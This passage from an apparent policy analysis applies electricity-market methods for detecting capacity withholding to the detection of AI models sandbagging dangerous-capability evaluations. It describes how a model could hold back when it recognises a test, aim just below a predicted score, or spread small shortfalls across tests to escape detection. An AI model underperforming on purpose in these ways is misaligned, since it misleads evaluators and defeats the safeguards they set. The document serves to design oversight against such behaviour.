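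All of these are promises about effort. ISO-NE can compare a station's output with the megawatts its owner promised, but a developer promises only to test well, so a low score is not in itself a breach. To prove a breach, an investigator would have to show that better elicitation was available and that the developer should have used it.

Governments first gained access to unreleased models by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release, and the UK's AI Security Institute has also tested models before release. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand the access it needs, but only if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. This power is narrower than ISO-NE's power to order an audit at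 any time.

### Whom the duty can bind

A must-offer rule for AI would require a developer to run an agreed set of tests with full elicitation and explain every missing result. It would work best against sandbagging by developers. A developer that trained its model to fail, or dropped tasks the model would pass, would have to admit it or submit a false report. The false report could itself be an offence, as it was for the power companies that misled grid operators, and could often be easier to prove than the motive behind it.

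The developer would receive permission to sell the model in return for the duty, as a power-station owner receives a capacity payment, so FERC's concern about unpaid duties would be met. But if the duty applied only to models on sale, a developer could avoid the tests by keeping its most capable model for internal use, much as an owner in MISO's region could avoid withholding penalties by staying out of the capacity auction.

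The duty would not bind the model, because a regulator cannot penalize something that signs no reports and has no profits to repay. The developer could run every required task with full effort and truthfully record a failure when the model had deliberately underperformed. If the model is sandbagging, the duty could only produce better evidence and give the developer a reason to look for the cause.

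A regulator could strengthen that reason by holding the developer responsible for any dangerous ability its tests had missed, whoever hid it. Electricity regulation offers a loose precedent. Thompson Coburn reports that Cordova Energy agreed to a civil penalty even though the inaccurate derates it had submitted for about three months were a mistake. But a developer facing a fine for a missed ability might stop looking for one after release. FERC reduces this problem by treating self-reports leniently. Skucas notes that all 153 self-reported matters described in FERC's 2025 enforcement report closed without a penalty. An AI regulator could be as lenient with developers that promptly reported an ability they had missed.

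Unannounced test runs would also need changes for AI models. ISO-NE can tell a station that an audit has begun with little harm, because the machine can't respond to the news and its staff have little time to interfere, but a model that recognised a test could hold back immediately. ISO-NE's practice of sampling past responses to ordinary orders is a better starting point, since a model that treated its everyday work as a test would perform worse everywhere. However, most everyday work doesn't require dangerous abilities, and a new model has little history to sample before release.

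A power-station owner that chooses its best hours for a seasonal audit gets a higher rating and can sell more capacity. A developer testing for dangerous abilities has the opposite incentive, and may prefer to submit the model's lowest-scoring run. A regulator should therefore require developers to submit every run, and normally base its decisions on the highest-scoring one.

### An outage report for every missing result

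Power-station owners have to explain why capacity is missing, and a developer could similarly explain why its model failed at each task it never succeeded at. The table shows one possible format for these reports.

| What happened | Power-station equivalent | What the developer would record | How an evaluator could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused the task | Working capacity that the owner does not offer | The full exchange, and the result from a version trained not to refuse | Repeat the task with that version |
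| The model tried and failed | Unplanned outage | Every attempt, where each went wrong and the suspected cause | Read the attempts and repeat some of them |
| The model had limited time or tools | Derate | The limits, who set them and why | Repeat the task without the limits |
| The testing software broke | Fault on a power line outside the station | Error logs and the date of the repair | Run the task again after the repair |
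| The developer left the task out | Planned maintenance | The reason, the date and who approved it | Compare the results with the original task list |

The developer and the regulator would have to agree on the task list before testing began, or nobody outside the company would know if a task was missing. Each report should identify the exact version of the model. Power-station owners must correct their offers when a station's condition changes. Developers could likewise update their reports whenever further training, new tools or experience after release revealed an ability the tests had missed.

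Developers would often have to guess why a model failed. An engineer can open a pump and find the broken part, but a developer may see only that the model's answer was wrong. The form should therefore allow "unknown" as a reason. A regulator could then look for clusters of unexplained failures, especially on tasks where success would have led to stricter safeguards.

Green Mountain's conflicting records suggest another check, which is to compare a developer's reported test results with what it tells customers and investors about its models and how its own staff use them. If a developer reported that its model had failed every hacking task, while its security team relied on the same model to find software flaws, the regulator would have good reason to look closer. This evidence would be useful whether the developer or the model was responsible for the low score.

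A weak model fails many tasks because it can't do them, and explaining every failure in writing could overwhelm both the developer and the regulator. Software could record the attempts automatically, and the developer could explain only surprising failures, such as failing a hard task that an earlier version had solved. The regulator would need to define "surprising" in advance. If the definition were as vague as MISO's test for a reasonable economic decision, cautious developers would explain everything, and a developer with something to hide could leave out a failure and argue that this was reasonable.

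## Estimating what a power station or model could have done

A regulator needs an estimate of what the station or model could have delivered before it can call a failure surprising. Electricity regulators estimate the price a station would offer under competition, called its reference level, and the amount it would offer, called its reference quantity. Economists studying a whole market can instead simulate the prices competition would have produced. Many of the figures behind these estimates come from the companies under suspicion, and the simulations leave out much of what a station's operators have to deal with.

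### Reference levels

*Redesigning Automated Market Power Mitigation in Electricity Markets* (Adelowo and Bohland, 2022) describes how American grid operators set reference levels. ISO-NE, MISO and New York's operator start with the mean or median of the offers they accepted from the station over the past 90 days, counting only competitive periods, and adjust it for changes in fuel prices. ISO-NE treats an hour as competitive if it scheduled the station because the station's offer was cheap enough, while MISO counts hours without congested power lines. New York's rules don't define "competitive".

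If this method is unsuitable, the operator can average the lowest quarter of local market prices (the lowest half in New York) from the hours when the station ran in the past 90 days. The owner was willing to run the station at those prices, so its costs are probably no higher.

The operator can also calculate the station's costs directly. Suppose the efficient gas-fired station in the invented market burns seven units of gas to produce one megawatt-hour, and gas costs $5 a unit. Fuel then costs $35, and another $5 for maintenance and pollution permits brings the reference level to $40. The result is accurate if the inputs are right, but the owner supplies many of them and benefits from overstating them. PJM relies on this method, and its market monitor has described owners reporting their costs strategically. ISO-NE, MISO and New York's operator treat the method as the last resort.

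### How an owner can raise its own reference level

On the hot afternoon in the invented market, the old gas station sets the price at $60. The owner of the efficient gas station could offer at $59 instead of the station's $40 cost, and the operator would still accept it and pay $60. On the mild evening, the operator doesn't need the efficient station at either price, so no accepted offer enters the record. If every hour resembled one of these two, the station's reference level after 90 days would be $59, and the owner would have lost no money by raising it. A later offer of $75 would then look like a moderate increase, although it is nearly double the station's cost.

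Economists call this reference creep. Adelowo and Bohland cite a 2011 laboratory experiment by Shawhan and colleagues in which bidders with enough market power had an incentive to raise their offers while they were unrestricted, to increase their later reference levels. None of the operators' rules that Adelowo and Bohland examined included a way to detect or correct reference creep.

This is circular, because the operator judges an owner's conduct against a record the owner created. An owner that suddenly raises its offers will stand out, but one that has always made high offers will appear normal. A regulator that relies only on this record therefore gives owners a reason to withhold capacity consistently.

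### A test of other methods in Spain and Portugal

Adelowo and Bohland tested the New York method and three alternatives on offers from coal and gas stations in the Iberian market. They calculated each station's marginal cost from its efficiency, fuel and carbon prices, maintenance and taxes, then used each method to estimate that cost for a week in December 2017 from up to 90 days of earlier offers. The New York method's estimates were off by an average of €11.53 per MWh, in a period when the market price never fell below about €41.

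The first alternative assumes that each company makes the offer that earns it the most, and works back to its cost. The reasoning is that of the withholding formula: at the most profitable offer, the gain from withholding one more megawatt equals the margin lost on it. Rearranged, this gives:

marginal cost = offer − slope × (output − forward sales)

If a company has 500 MW of unsold output, and each megawatt withheld raises the price by €0.02, an offer of €60 includes a €10 markup and implies a marginal cost of €50. This method reduced the average error to €8.92. It can recover the marginal cost from a high offer, but it depends on forward sales, which Adelowo and Bohland had to estimate.

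Their second alternative deals with the cost of starting a station. An owner may offer a high price because starting a cold boiler is expensive, and the New York method can then overestimate the station's running cost. Iberian owners usually make a very low offer for the first part of a station's output if it is already running and they want to keep it on. Adelowo and Bohland therefore used only hours in which at least one offer for a station was below €30, and the error fell to €7.27.

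The most accurate method also pooled the offers of similar stations. An algorithm sorted 89 stations by size and efficiency into large coal, small coal, large gas and small gas. Each station's reference level came from the offers of its whole group, which reduced the error to €2.77. An owner could no longer easily raise the reference level alone, because other owners would have to raise their offers too. A station with offers far above those of its group would also stand out.

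This protection is weaker when a few companies own most of a group. In the Iberian sample, six companies produced all the coal power. The test may also slightly overstate the accuracy of the newer methods, because Adelowo and Bohland left start-up costs out of the "true" costs, which probably favoured any method that removes offers affected by start-up costs. The improvement from pooling is still large, which suggests that similar stations with different owners are a better guide to a station's costs than its own past offers.

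### Reference quantities

A regulator looking for physical withholding needs a reference quantity instead of a reference price. In its *Stakeholder Engagement Pre-Reading* (2020), the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), which runs Ontario's grid, proposed starting from a station's installed capacity and subtracting any outages and derates. For wind and solar farms, whose output depends on the weather, it would use its own forecast. The operator planned to compare offers with these quantities after the event. It can replace an excessive price before the auction, but it can't ask a station to produce more than its owner has offered.

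Installed capacity is a good starting point because an owner can't lower it by making small offers for years. Subtracting reported faults from it is less secure because the owner makes the reports. If the owner of the 300 MW nuclear station reports a 100 MW fault, the reference quantity falls to 200 MW, and an offer of 200 MW leaves no shortfall. This is correct if the fault is real, but a false report would hide 100 MW of withholding, so someone still has to check the report.

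Some stations also have a daily energy limit, which is the most electricity the operator can schedule from them in a day. A hydropower station with little water might need a low limit, but an owner could also set one to withhold output. Ontario's operator was considering using the median of the limits submitted over the previous 30 days as the reference. Suppose a station's normal limit is 2,000 MWh and its owner submits 1,200 MWh on 16 of the 30 days. The reference then falls to 1,200 MWh.

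To prevent this, the operator proposed to leave out days on which the station had failed the tests for withholding. If the station failed on three of the 16 low days, 13 low days and 14 normal ones would remain, and the median would return to 2,000 MWh. However, the operator planned to test only when competition was restricted, and a day would be left out only if the low limit had also raised the price by more than a set amount. Low limits on quiet days would therefore stay in the record. A patient owner could use those days to lower the reference before a day when withholding would be profitable, much as the gas-station owner raised its reference level with offers that cost it nothing.

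Ontario also gives owners ways to dispute the figures. Under the 2020 proposal, an owner that failed the tests would have five business days to argue that its reference quantity was wrong. Owners can also ask an independent consultant to review their reference levels and quantities, according to a tender notice on MERX. Such checks matter because a general rule can miss differences between stations. IESO's *Market Power Mitigation Working Group* (2025) records an acknowledgement that a station's unusual operating characteristics could make ordinary behaviour look like physical withholding. The operator was willing to receive details of such characteristics before its investigators sent an owner a letter about withholding.

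### A simulated competitive market: California in 2000

In the summer of 2000, wholesale electricity prices in California were nearly 500% higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999. Gas had become more expensive, demand had grown and neighbouring states were sending less power. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, Joskow and Kahn (2002) asked how much of the increase these changes could explain. Southern California Edison, a utility that had to buy power at the high prices, commissioned their research.

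They built a supply curve for each month from public data on the efficiency of gas-fired stations and the price of gas. They reduced most stations' capacity by the usual rate of breakdowns, between 6% and 13% for gas-fired stations. They also estimated how much hydropower was available at busy times and how far imports would have fallen if prices had been lower. Finally, they divided each month's hours into 100 levels of demand and found the price at which supply would have met each one.

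Stations around Los Angeles also needed permits to emit nitrogen oxides. The permits cost $1 to $2 a pound early in the year and about $35 by late August. Joskow and Kahn calculated the competitive price for permit costs from zero to $35 a pound, which is why the table gives ranges.

| Month in 2000 | Actual average price ($/MWh) | Simulated competitive price ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| May | 47 | 55–65 |
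| June | 120 | 65–75 |
| July | 106 | 59–67 |
| August | 166 | 87–105 |
| September | 115 | 74–89 |

In June, the actual price was at least $45 above the simulated one, even assuming the most expensive permits. The May figures give some idea of the simulation's error, because the actual price that month was $8 to $17 below the simulated competitive price. An error of that size could account for much of September's gap of at least $26, but a smaller part of the gap in June or August.

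A high price doesn't show who withheld capacity, so Joskow and Kahn also looked for missing output. They chose hours when the price was high enough for almost every gas-fired station to make a profit, and excluded hours when congestion could have kept power from flowing north. In June, 96 hours met both conditions. During those hours, four companies' stations in the southern part of the state had a capacity of 11,308 MW but produced only 7,394 MW on average. The grid operator might have been holding up to 1,326 MW of the difference in reserve. Nearly 2,600 MW remained unexplained, at a time when losing 1,000 MW could raise the cost of the last station needed by more than half.

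Dynegy's stations produced 47% less than their capacity, Reliant's 34% less, and the stations owned by AES and controlled by the trading company Williams 31% less. Duke, the supplier with forward contracts, produced only 6% less, and those contracts apparently covered about 90% of its output. In the north, reserves could account for all the missing output, so Joskow and Kahn drew no conclusion there.

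Breakdowns might still have explained the shortfall at the southern stations. Between June and September, the unexplained shortfall was 15% to 24% of capacity, while the usual breakdown rate was about 7.5%. But the result depends heavily on how one treats stations that were completely off. In their strictest check, Joskow and Kahn assumed that every such station was broken, and counted only the missing output of stations that were running. After subtracting the reserves, this left about 440 MW unexplained in June and nothing in August. They thought the true figures were higher, because hydropower and imports had probably supplied some of the reserves. Even so, most of the apparent withholding was at stations that were producing nothing, where outsiders could not tell a broken machine from a working one.

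### When modelling error looks like withholding

Hogan and Harvey (2001) disputed an earlier version of this analysis in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding*. According to Joskow and Kahn, they argued that inefficient market rules, and the uncertainty those rules cause, could explain all the behaviour that looked like withholding. Rajaraman and Alvarado (2002), in *(Dis)Proving Market Power*, explain in detail how this could happen. They are sympathetic to the objection and had discussed their paper with Hogan and Harvey.

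Most simulations treat each hour separately, but a station is limited in how fast it can change its output. In one of Rajaraman and Alvarado's examples, a station should produce 50 MW at the first hour's price and 100 MW at the second hour's. If it can add only 30 MW an hour, it will reach 80 MW, and the simulation will show a 20 MW shortfall even though nobody withheld anything.

Starting a station also costs money. Suppose the price exceeds a 100 MW station's running cost by $20 per MWh for two hours. Running it would earn the owner $4,000, so if it costs $10,000 to start, the owner should leave it off. An hourly simulation that ignored the start-up cost would count 100 MW as withheld in both hours. The owner must also decide before knowing the price, and a reasonable forecast may turn out to be wrong. Rajaraman and Alvarado add that simulations tend to simplify hydropower, congestion and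 the market for reserves.

The economist Timothy Brennan, writing in Regulation (2003), raised a different problem with comparing prices and running costs. If a station runs only at the busiest times, its owner has to recover the cost of building it during those hours, or nobody would build it. In his example, a station costs $30 per MWh to run, but the competitive price at peak times is $200, because the owner has only 450 hours a year to recover the investment. A researcher who expected a price of $30 would wrongly infer market power. Brennan recommended looking for profitable capacity that owners had kept off the market, as Joskow and Kahn did in the second part of their study.

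Joskow and Kahn had already replied to Hogan and Harvey in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* (2001). They accepted some criticisms and made nine changes to their simulation, including a smaller allowance for reserves and more levels of demand. They also added payments for reserves to the actual price. The gap for June grew from $57 to $90. They repeated the search for missing output only for June, when few people expected prices to stay so high and owners therefore had less reason to save their stations' limited running hours for later in the summer.

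Joskow and Kahn's best argument was that honest mistakes should go in both directions. Owners who found prices hard to predict would sometimes have kept a station off when it could have made money, and sometimes run one at a loss. Hogan and Harvey had found that Alamitos 2 lost money on 17 June. Joskow and Kahn examined 660 cases, each covering one generating unit on one day, and found no other loss. Random forecasting errors would hardly have produced so many idle stations and only one unprofitable run.

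The comparison with Duke also supports them, but Hogan and Harvey objected that AES had sold more of its output in advance than any other company and still had unusually many breakdowns. Joskow and Kahn answered that AES had in effect rented its stations to Williams. Williams decided how much the stations produced and gained if the price rose, so the agreement did not remove the motive to withhold.

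Joskow and Kahn conceded that they could not prove any particular generating unit had been withheld for strategic reasons, and that all the outages might have been genuine. They argued that the gap was large enough that the companies should have to prove their stations had broken down. This is a reasonable use of an imperfect benchmark. The price gap and the missing output made withholding the most likely explanation for the market as a whole, but a regulator would have needed the companies' maintenance records to identify a false outage.

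Rajaraman and Alvarado preferred to examine one station at a time and estimate what an owner with no influence over the price would have done, given the station's start-up costs and the forecasts available. This avoids many of the errors in a simulation of the whole market. But they acknowledged that their calculation can't detect a false or exaggerated breakdown, so for those cases they examined the owner's incentives instead.

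### What a model's reference quantity could be

An AI model has no equivalent of installed capacity, the maximum output that engineers can work out from a turbine's design. An evaluator can't work out a model's hacking ability from its size, so they would have to predict its score from other evidence. The likely sources of that evidence resemble those that electricity regulators use.

The model's scores on other tests are the closest equivalent of a station's past offers. Suppose earlier models usually scored ten points lower on a hacking test than on a programming test, with a typical error of five points. An evaluator would expect a new model that scored 80 at programming to score about 70 at hacking. If it scored 40, the developer would have to explain a 30-point shortfall. The developer might, for example, have removed hacking material from the training data. That would be equivalent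 to a genuine outage, and the developer should be able to produce records of it.

This prediction can be circular in the same way as a reference level. If the model had also held back at programming and scored 50, the evaluator would have expected 40 at hacking and found nothing wrong. The problem may be worse than in electricity, because a power-station owner needs weeks to change its record. A model could have been holding back since its first test, which would leave no earlier, honest results to compare with the later ones.

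Evaluators could reduce the problem by predicting a model's performance from abilities it has little reason to hide, much as grid operators take reference levels from competitive periods. Ordinary programming is one such ability, because a model that seemed poor at it would be less useful to customers and its developer would probably train it further. This would work less well if the model learned how evaluators made their predictions, since it would then have a reason to do slightly worse at programming too, just as a power-station owner can raise its offers in quiet hours to raise the reference level used in busy ones.

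### Predictions from related models

Evaluators could also predict a model's score from the scores of similar models, as Adelowo and Bohland did with similar stations. The standard for judging a model would then not depend on that model's results alone. If a smaller model from the same family scored 70 on the hacking test, a score of 40 from the larger one would need an explanation.

But Adelowo and Bohland's method works because a group contains stations with different owners. A developer trains the models in one family on much of the same material, so they may all have learned the same reason to hold back. If that material included documents about penalties for high scores, like those in *Propensities Please*, every model in the family might score low and none would stand out. Models from other developers would be a safer comparison, though their training would differ more, making the prediction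 less exact.

Older models are useful for comparison because those too weak to recognise a test had little opportunity to sandbag on it, so their scores are more likely to reflect their real ability. But the evaluator would have to extrapolate from weak models to strong ones, and the error would grow with the gap between them. Evaluators could also copy Ontario's proposal and discard the results of any model they later found to be sandbagging, though, as in Ontario, this would remove only the cases they had caught.

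### Predictions from training

The least circular evidence would come from how the developer built the model, including its training compute (the amount of calculation that went into it) and its loss (how badly it predicts text it has not seen). These correspond to the fuel use and efficiency that go into a power station's costs. A model would probably find it hard to hide ability when its loss is measured early in training, because training directly corrects the errors that loss measures.

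It is difficult to estimate a particular ability from these figures. Two models with the same loss may differ greatly at hacking if one was trained on more security software. Later training and better tools can also add abilities without changing the original loss, and a formula based on older models may fail when developers find better training methods. The developer also holds the figures, and could understate the compute it used so that evaluators expect less of the model, as a power-station owner can overstate its fuel costs. Evaluators would therefore need access to the original training records.

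### How accurate a prediction must be

A model can hide roughly as much ability as the prediction's margin of error. If predictions are typically wrong by ten points, a ten-point shortfall is weak evidence of sandbagging. A shortfall that size may be enough to put a model below the score that would require its developer to add safeguards. A model that could guess the prediction might aim just below it.

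Evaluators could learn more from many tests than from one. Joskow and Kahn's argument about mistakes suggests that if a prediction method is merely inaccurate, models should score above the predictions about as often as below them, and the errors should be similar for dangerous and harmless tasks. If a model repeatedly fell short on dangerous tasks but matched the predictions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, inaccuracy would be a less convincing explanation. A gap in the training data could also produce this pattern, so evaluators would have to rule that out before suspecting sandbagging.

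A method that predicts ordinary models' scores well may still fail to detect sandbagging. Those models may have had no reason to underperform, whereas a sandbagging model might suppress the scores that the prediction relies on. To test a method, researchers could measure several models' full abilities and then train some of them to hold back, either on dangerous tasks alone or on related tasks as well. A second group, who did not know which models had been trained this way, would predict all the scores and try to identify the sandbagging models. The first group could then count the misses and false alarms. Joskow and Kahn could not check their work this way, because nobody could tell them which Californian outages were genuine.

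## Conduct and impact tests

A shortfall from a reference quantity may be too small to matter, or may have a good explanation. Grid operators use two tests to decide which shortfalls to pursue. A conduct test checks whether an offer departs from its reference by more than a set threshold, and an impact test checks whether that departure changed the market price by more than a set threshold.

Ontario's operator, IESO, has had such tests for physical withholding since it launched a redesigned market in May 2025. IESO's *Market Manual 14* (2025) explains the procedure. The thresholds come from the market rules, which IESO (2024) drafted before the launch. In December 2025, an amendment described in IESO's *Post Go-Live True-Ups for the Renewed Market* (2025) changed some neighbouring rules but not the thresholds.

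### When the operator can test

IESO can test a station only if the electricity price at its location is above $25 per MWh (in Canadian dollars). The station must also be able to supply at least 10 MW, alone or together with others under the same control. Finally, competition must be restricted, which can happen in several ways:

- The station is in an area where the power lines bringing in electricity were full in more than 4% of hours over the past year, or more than 15% of the past five days, and a line is full again.
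- Congestion is adding more than $25 to the price at the station.
- Competition is weak across the whole province. IESO's 2020 design paper gave the example of hours when prices are high and Ontario can't import more from New York or Michigan.

Even then, IESO may choose not to test. According to the design paper, IESO would skip cases where it lacked reliable information or where the work was out of proportion to the likely effect on prices. So an owner that has never paid a charge may still have withheld capacity.

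### The conduct test

The thresholds are stricter in the areas that are congested most often. Where the table gives two figures, the smaller one applies.

| Where competition is restricted | Shortfall that one station may not exceed | Shortfall that stations under the same control may not exceed together | Price rise that the shortfall may not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an often or recently congested area | 2% or 5 MW | 5 MW | 50% or $25 per MWh |
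| Elsewhere | 10% or 100 MW | 5% or 200 MW | 100% or $50 per MWh |

An owner can't avoid the test by making no offer, because IESO counts a missing offer as an offer of zero.

The manual gives an example of five stations in a recently congested area, all controlled by one company. Each has a reference quantity of 200 MW and offers 198 MW. The threshold for one station is 2% of its reference quantity, or 4 MW, so each station's 2 MW shortfall passes. But the combined shortfall is 10 MW, twice the 5 MW that the pooled test allows, so all five fail. Without the pooled test, a company could withhold a little at every station and still pass.

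The 2020 design paper had no pooled test for such areas. It proposed failing a single station that was just 1 MW short, so each of the five would have failed on its own. The final rules allow a larger shortfall at one station but limit the total.

Pooling depends on knowing who controls each station. Ontario's rules require a company to disclose anyone who can decide its offers under an agreement and receives more than 10% of the resulting payments. This requirement seems designed for arrangements like the one in California, where Williams decided how much AES's stations produced. The pooled test would still miss five separate companies that each withheld 2 MW.

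New York's operator, NYISO, includes an initial threshold of 10% of a generator's capability in its *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*. Ontario's IESO applies the same percentage to a single station outside its most congested areas. This is probably not a coincidence, since IESO said it had based its proposed thresholds on practice elsewhere.

### Rerunning the market

If an offer fails the conduct test, IESO simulates the market twice. The first simulation uses the offers as the owners made them. The second adds the missing megawatts at the station's reference level, which is an estimate of its costs, and keeps the other inputs the same. The offer fails the impact test if the price in the first simulation exceeds the price in the second by more than the threshold. If several stations under the same control fail the conduct test for the same reason, IESO restores their missing output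 together.

Suppose the owner of the nuclear station in the invented market offers 200 of its 300 MW on the hot afternoon, when competition is weak everywhere. The offer clearly fails the conduct test. The simulated price is $200 with the offer as made and $60 with the missing 100 MW restored. The $140 difference exceeds the $50 threshold, so the offer also fails the impact test.

The impact test lets some profitable withholding through. On the mild evening, the same withholding raises the price by $10, from $30 to $40. The threshold is $30, or 100% of the lower price, so the offer passes. If the owner had no other stations, it would gain nothing from this. But if it also owned the wind farm, it would earn an extra $10 on each of 400 MW and lose $2,000 on the withheld capacity, for a net gain of $2,000 an hour.

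An owner might also be able to weaken the second simulation. The price in an offer can't fall as the quantity rises, so IESO can't add the missing output at less than the highest price in the offer. Suppose the nuclear station's owner offers 190 MW at $10 and 10 MW at $160. IESO would then have to add the missing 100 MW at $160, and the simulated market price would fall only from $200 to $160, which is within the threshold. In an often congested area, where the threshold is $25, the offer would still fail. IESO also tests for excessive prices, but correcting the price of the 10 MW would not have lowered the market price, because the operator would still have needed the oil station. This weakness is an inference from the manual, and no owner appears to have exploited it in a published case.

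### Why missing output has to wait

IESO can replace an excessive price with the reference level before the auction, but it can't safely schedule output that nobody has offered. If the nuclear station's pump really had failed, a schedule that included the missing 100 MW would leave the grid short of electricity. Under NYISO's *Mitigation Measures* (2010), New York's operator similarly replaces excessive offers with a default offer, but has separate provisions for false outage reports where replacement isn't feasible.

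Buyers have therefore already paid the higher price when Ontario's procedure begins. IESO has up to 180 days to send the owner a first notice. The owner then has 45 days, far longer than the 2020 proposal allowed, to ask for a different reference quantity and send supporting documents. The documents might concern an outage, the weather, water levels or a safety problem, or show that IESO's own staff asked for a smaller offer. IESO then has another 90 days to decide, so a case can last more than ten months.

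If the documents show that the station could have supplied a different amount, IESO repeats both tests with the new figure. Suppose the nuclear station's owner proves that a fault removed 80 of the missing 100 MW on the hot afternoon. The reference quantity falls to 220 MW, and the offer of 200 MW still fails the conduct test. But offering the other 20 MW would not have replaced the oil station, so the price would have been $200 anyway. The offer passes the impact test, and IESO closes the case even though the owner has not explained the missing 20 MW.

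An owner that fails again, or doesn't reply, receives a second notice and a charge. IESO doubles the charge if the same controlling company received one other second notice in the previous 18 months, and triples it if the company received more than one. According to the manual, this process does not review whether the owner complied with the market rules. A charge therefore doesn't establish that the owner broke a rule or lied about a fault.

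### PJM's three-pivotal-supplier test

Ontario looks at an owner's offer once competition is restricted. PJM, the mid-Atlantic operator, uses the three-pivotal-supplier test to decide whether competition is restricted. An owner fails if the market could not meet demand without that owner and the two largest other suppliers. PJM can then limit its offer to a price based on the owner's costs. PJM mainly applies the test to congested power lines, counting only the supply that can relieve the congestion.

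Applying a simplified version of the test to the whole invented market shows how strict it is. Suppose each station has a different owner. To test the owner of the oil station on the mild evening, PJM would remove that station's 100 MW, the nuclear station's 300 MW and 200 MW from one other station. The remaining 500 MW could not meet demand of 650 MW, so the owner would fail even though the oil station isn't running and the price is only $30. Every other owner would fail too.

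The test counts three suppliers because a few large companies may be able to keep prices high together even if the market could manage without any one of them. But it only identifies owners that might have market power, and doesn't show whether they used it. Capping an owner's price also doesn't bring back capacity that the owner never offered.

### False alarms and misses

A genuine breakdown raises the price as much as a false one, so the impact test does little to protect an honest owner when supply is tight. During a storm in January 2026, Ontario's gas-fired stations struggled to buy gas at higher prices or faced physical restrictions. IESO's *Update on Renewed Market Operations and Performance* (2026) reports that this removed up to 2,400 MW of capacity while electricity prices spiked. A test that ignored why the capacity was missing could have flagged many of these stations. IESO avoids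 this by subtracting reported outages and derates from the reference quantity.

Hydropower is another likely source of false alarms. CanREA (2020), a Canadian renewable energy association, passed on generators' concern that IESO's proposed estimates might not reflect what a hydropower station could produce in a given hour, and that owners might be penalized unfairly. The generators had an interest in lenient rules, but the right to reply should correct this kind of error. In July 2025, a working group that included several generators told IESO that it had found no unintended outcomes, but the tests had taken effect only two months earlier, too recently to say much about how often they are wrong. IESO publishes the number and total value of charges each month, but nobody can tell from these figures how much withholding the tests miss.

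The thresholds allow some withholding to go undetected. Outside the most congested areas, the nuclear station's owner can withhold 15 MW without failing, because the manual applies the 5% pooled limit even to a company with one station. If demand were 990 MW, withholding those 15 MW would force the operator to use the oil station and raise the price from $60 to $200. The owner would gain $39,150 an hour and still pass the conduct test, so IESO would never run the impact test. The owner would need a very good demand forecast, since withholding 15 MW raises the price this way only if demand is between 985 and 1,000 MW. Lower thresholds would allow less withholding but would also fail more owners who were honest and whose output had varied with the weather.

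Ontario's tests also leave out the owner's profit. An owner that had already sold most of its output forward could lose money by withholding and still fail both tests. The Market Surveillance Panel at the province's energy regulator checks whether the conduct was profitable, as well as whether it departed from competitive behaviour and had a material effect on the price (OEB, 2025). Checking profit could separate an owner that lost money from one that gained. A profit would not prove that the owner withheld deliberately, but a loss would make that less likely.

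### The same tests for an AI model

An evaluator could apply both tests to an AI model, as in the following example with invented figures. A developer must add strong safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more on a hacking test with 200 tasks. The evaluator predicts from other evidence that model A will score 70%, and uses this as the reference score. Model A scores 54%, so the developer would release it with light safeguards.

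The evaluator has to allow for two sources of error. The prediction is typically wrong by five points. The score also depends on which 200 tasks happen to be in the test, which adds a sampling error of about 3.5 points. If the two errors are independent, they combine to give:

combined error = √(5² + 3.5²) ≈ 6 points

The evaluator sets the conduct threshold at twice this, or 12 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one honest model in 40 will fail by chance. Model A's shortfall is 16 points, so it fails the conduct test.

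The impact test asks whether the reference score would have led to a different safety decision. The table compares model A with three others.

| Model | Reference score | Actual score | Shortfall (points) | Conduct test | Would the reference score change the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 54% | 16 | Fails | Yes, from light to strong |
| B | 40% | 24% | 16 | Fails | No, light either way |
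| C | 90% | 74% | 16 | Fails | No, strong either way |
| D | 64% | 57% | 7 | Passes | Yes, from light to strong |

Models A, B and C have the same shortfall, but only model A's affects the safeguards. The evaluator can spend its time on model A, where extra elicitation could prevent a dangerous release. The impact test also takes much less work than in electricity, because the evaluator only has to compare two scores with a threshold. The evaluator could therefore run this test first.

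The evaluator should still keep a record of model B's shortfall, so that B's low score doesn't pull down the next model's reference score.

Model D resembles the owner that withholds 15 MW. Its shortfall is small enough to pass the conduct test but large enough to avoid strong safeguards. The evaluator could lower the conduct threshold to six points whenever the reference and actual scores fall on opposite sides of the safety threshold, much as Ontario has stricter limits in congested areas. That would catch model D, but about one honest model in six would have a shortfall that large. A longer test would help only a little, because most of the error comes from the prediction. Even with unlimited tasks, the combined error would be five points.

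### The developer's reply

The evaluator would then send model A's developer a notice, and the developer could explain the shortfall. Suppose the developer shows that it removed hacking material from the training data. The evaluator might look at models trained on similar data and lower the reference score to 58%. The shortfall would then be four points, and light safeguards would be appropriate at either score, so the case would close.

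If the developer instead found that the testing software had cut the model off too early, the evaluator would repeat the test with more time. A new score of 68% would trigger strong safeguards, without anyone having to decide whether someone was at fault. The developer might have no explanation, or an honest but mistaken one. For example, its records could show that it removed hacking material, while the model was also holding back. The evaluator should therefore check that the explanation fits the pattern of failures, since removing material about one kind of attack should not make the model much worse at unrelated ones.

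An evaluator could treat a developer that left out the hacking test like an owner that made no offer. For the conduct test, the evaluator would count the missing result as zero, which would nearly always require an explanation. For the safety decision, the evaluator would use the reference score, so the developer would gain nothing by leaving the test out.

AI evaluators also have an advantage over grid operators because they can choose safeguards using an estimated score, whereas IESO can't supply a city with electricity that it only estimates a station could produce. An evaluator could apply strong safeguards to model A immediately and relax them if the developer explained the shortfall. This is closer to how IESO corrects an excessive price than to how it handles missing output. It would also avoid Ontario's long delay, which would be hard to accept for a dangerous model already in use.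 However, an honest developer would be burdened with strong safeguards while it waited for a decision.

### Many small shortfalls

A model could spread its underperformance over many tests, as the company in the manual's example spread its withholding over five stations. Suppose another model takes ten tests of dangerous abilities and scores five points below its reference on each. Every shortfall is within the 12-point threshold, so no single result would be flagged.

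A pooled test would use the average of the ten results. If the errors on the ten tests are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error in the average is about 6 ÷ √10, or 1.9 points. The threshold is twice that, or 3.8 points, so an average shortfall of five points fails.

However, the errors may not be independent. If the evaluator overestimated the model's general ability, all ten predictions will be too high. In the worst case, all ten share the whole five-point prediction error, and averaging reduces only the sampling error. The average then has an error of about 5.1 points, so a five-point shortfall would not be unusual. Megawatts are easier to add up, though a shared mistake in the reference quantities would cause the same problem for IESO.

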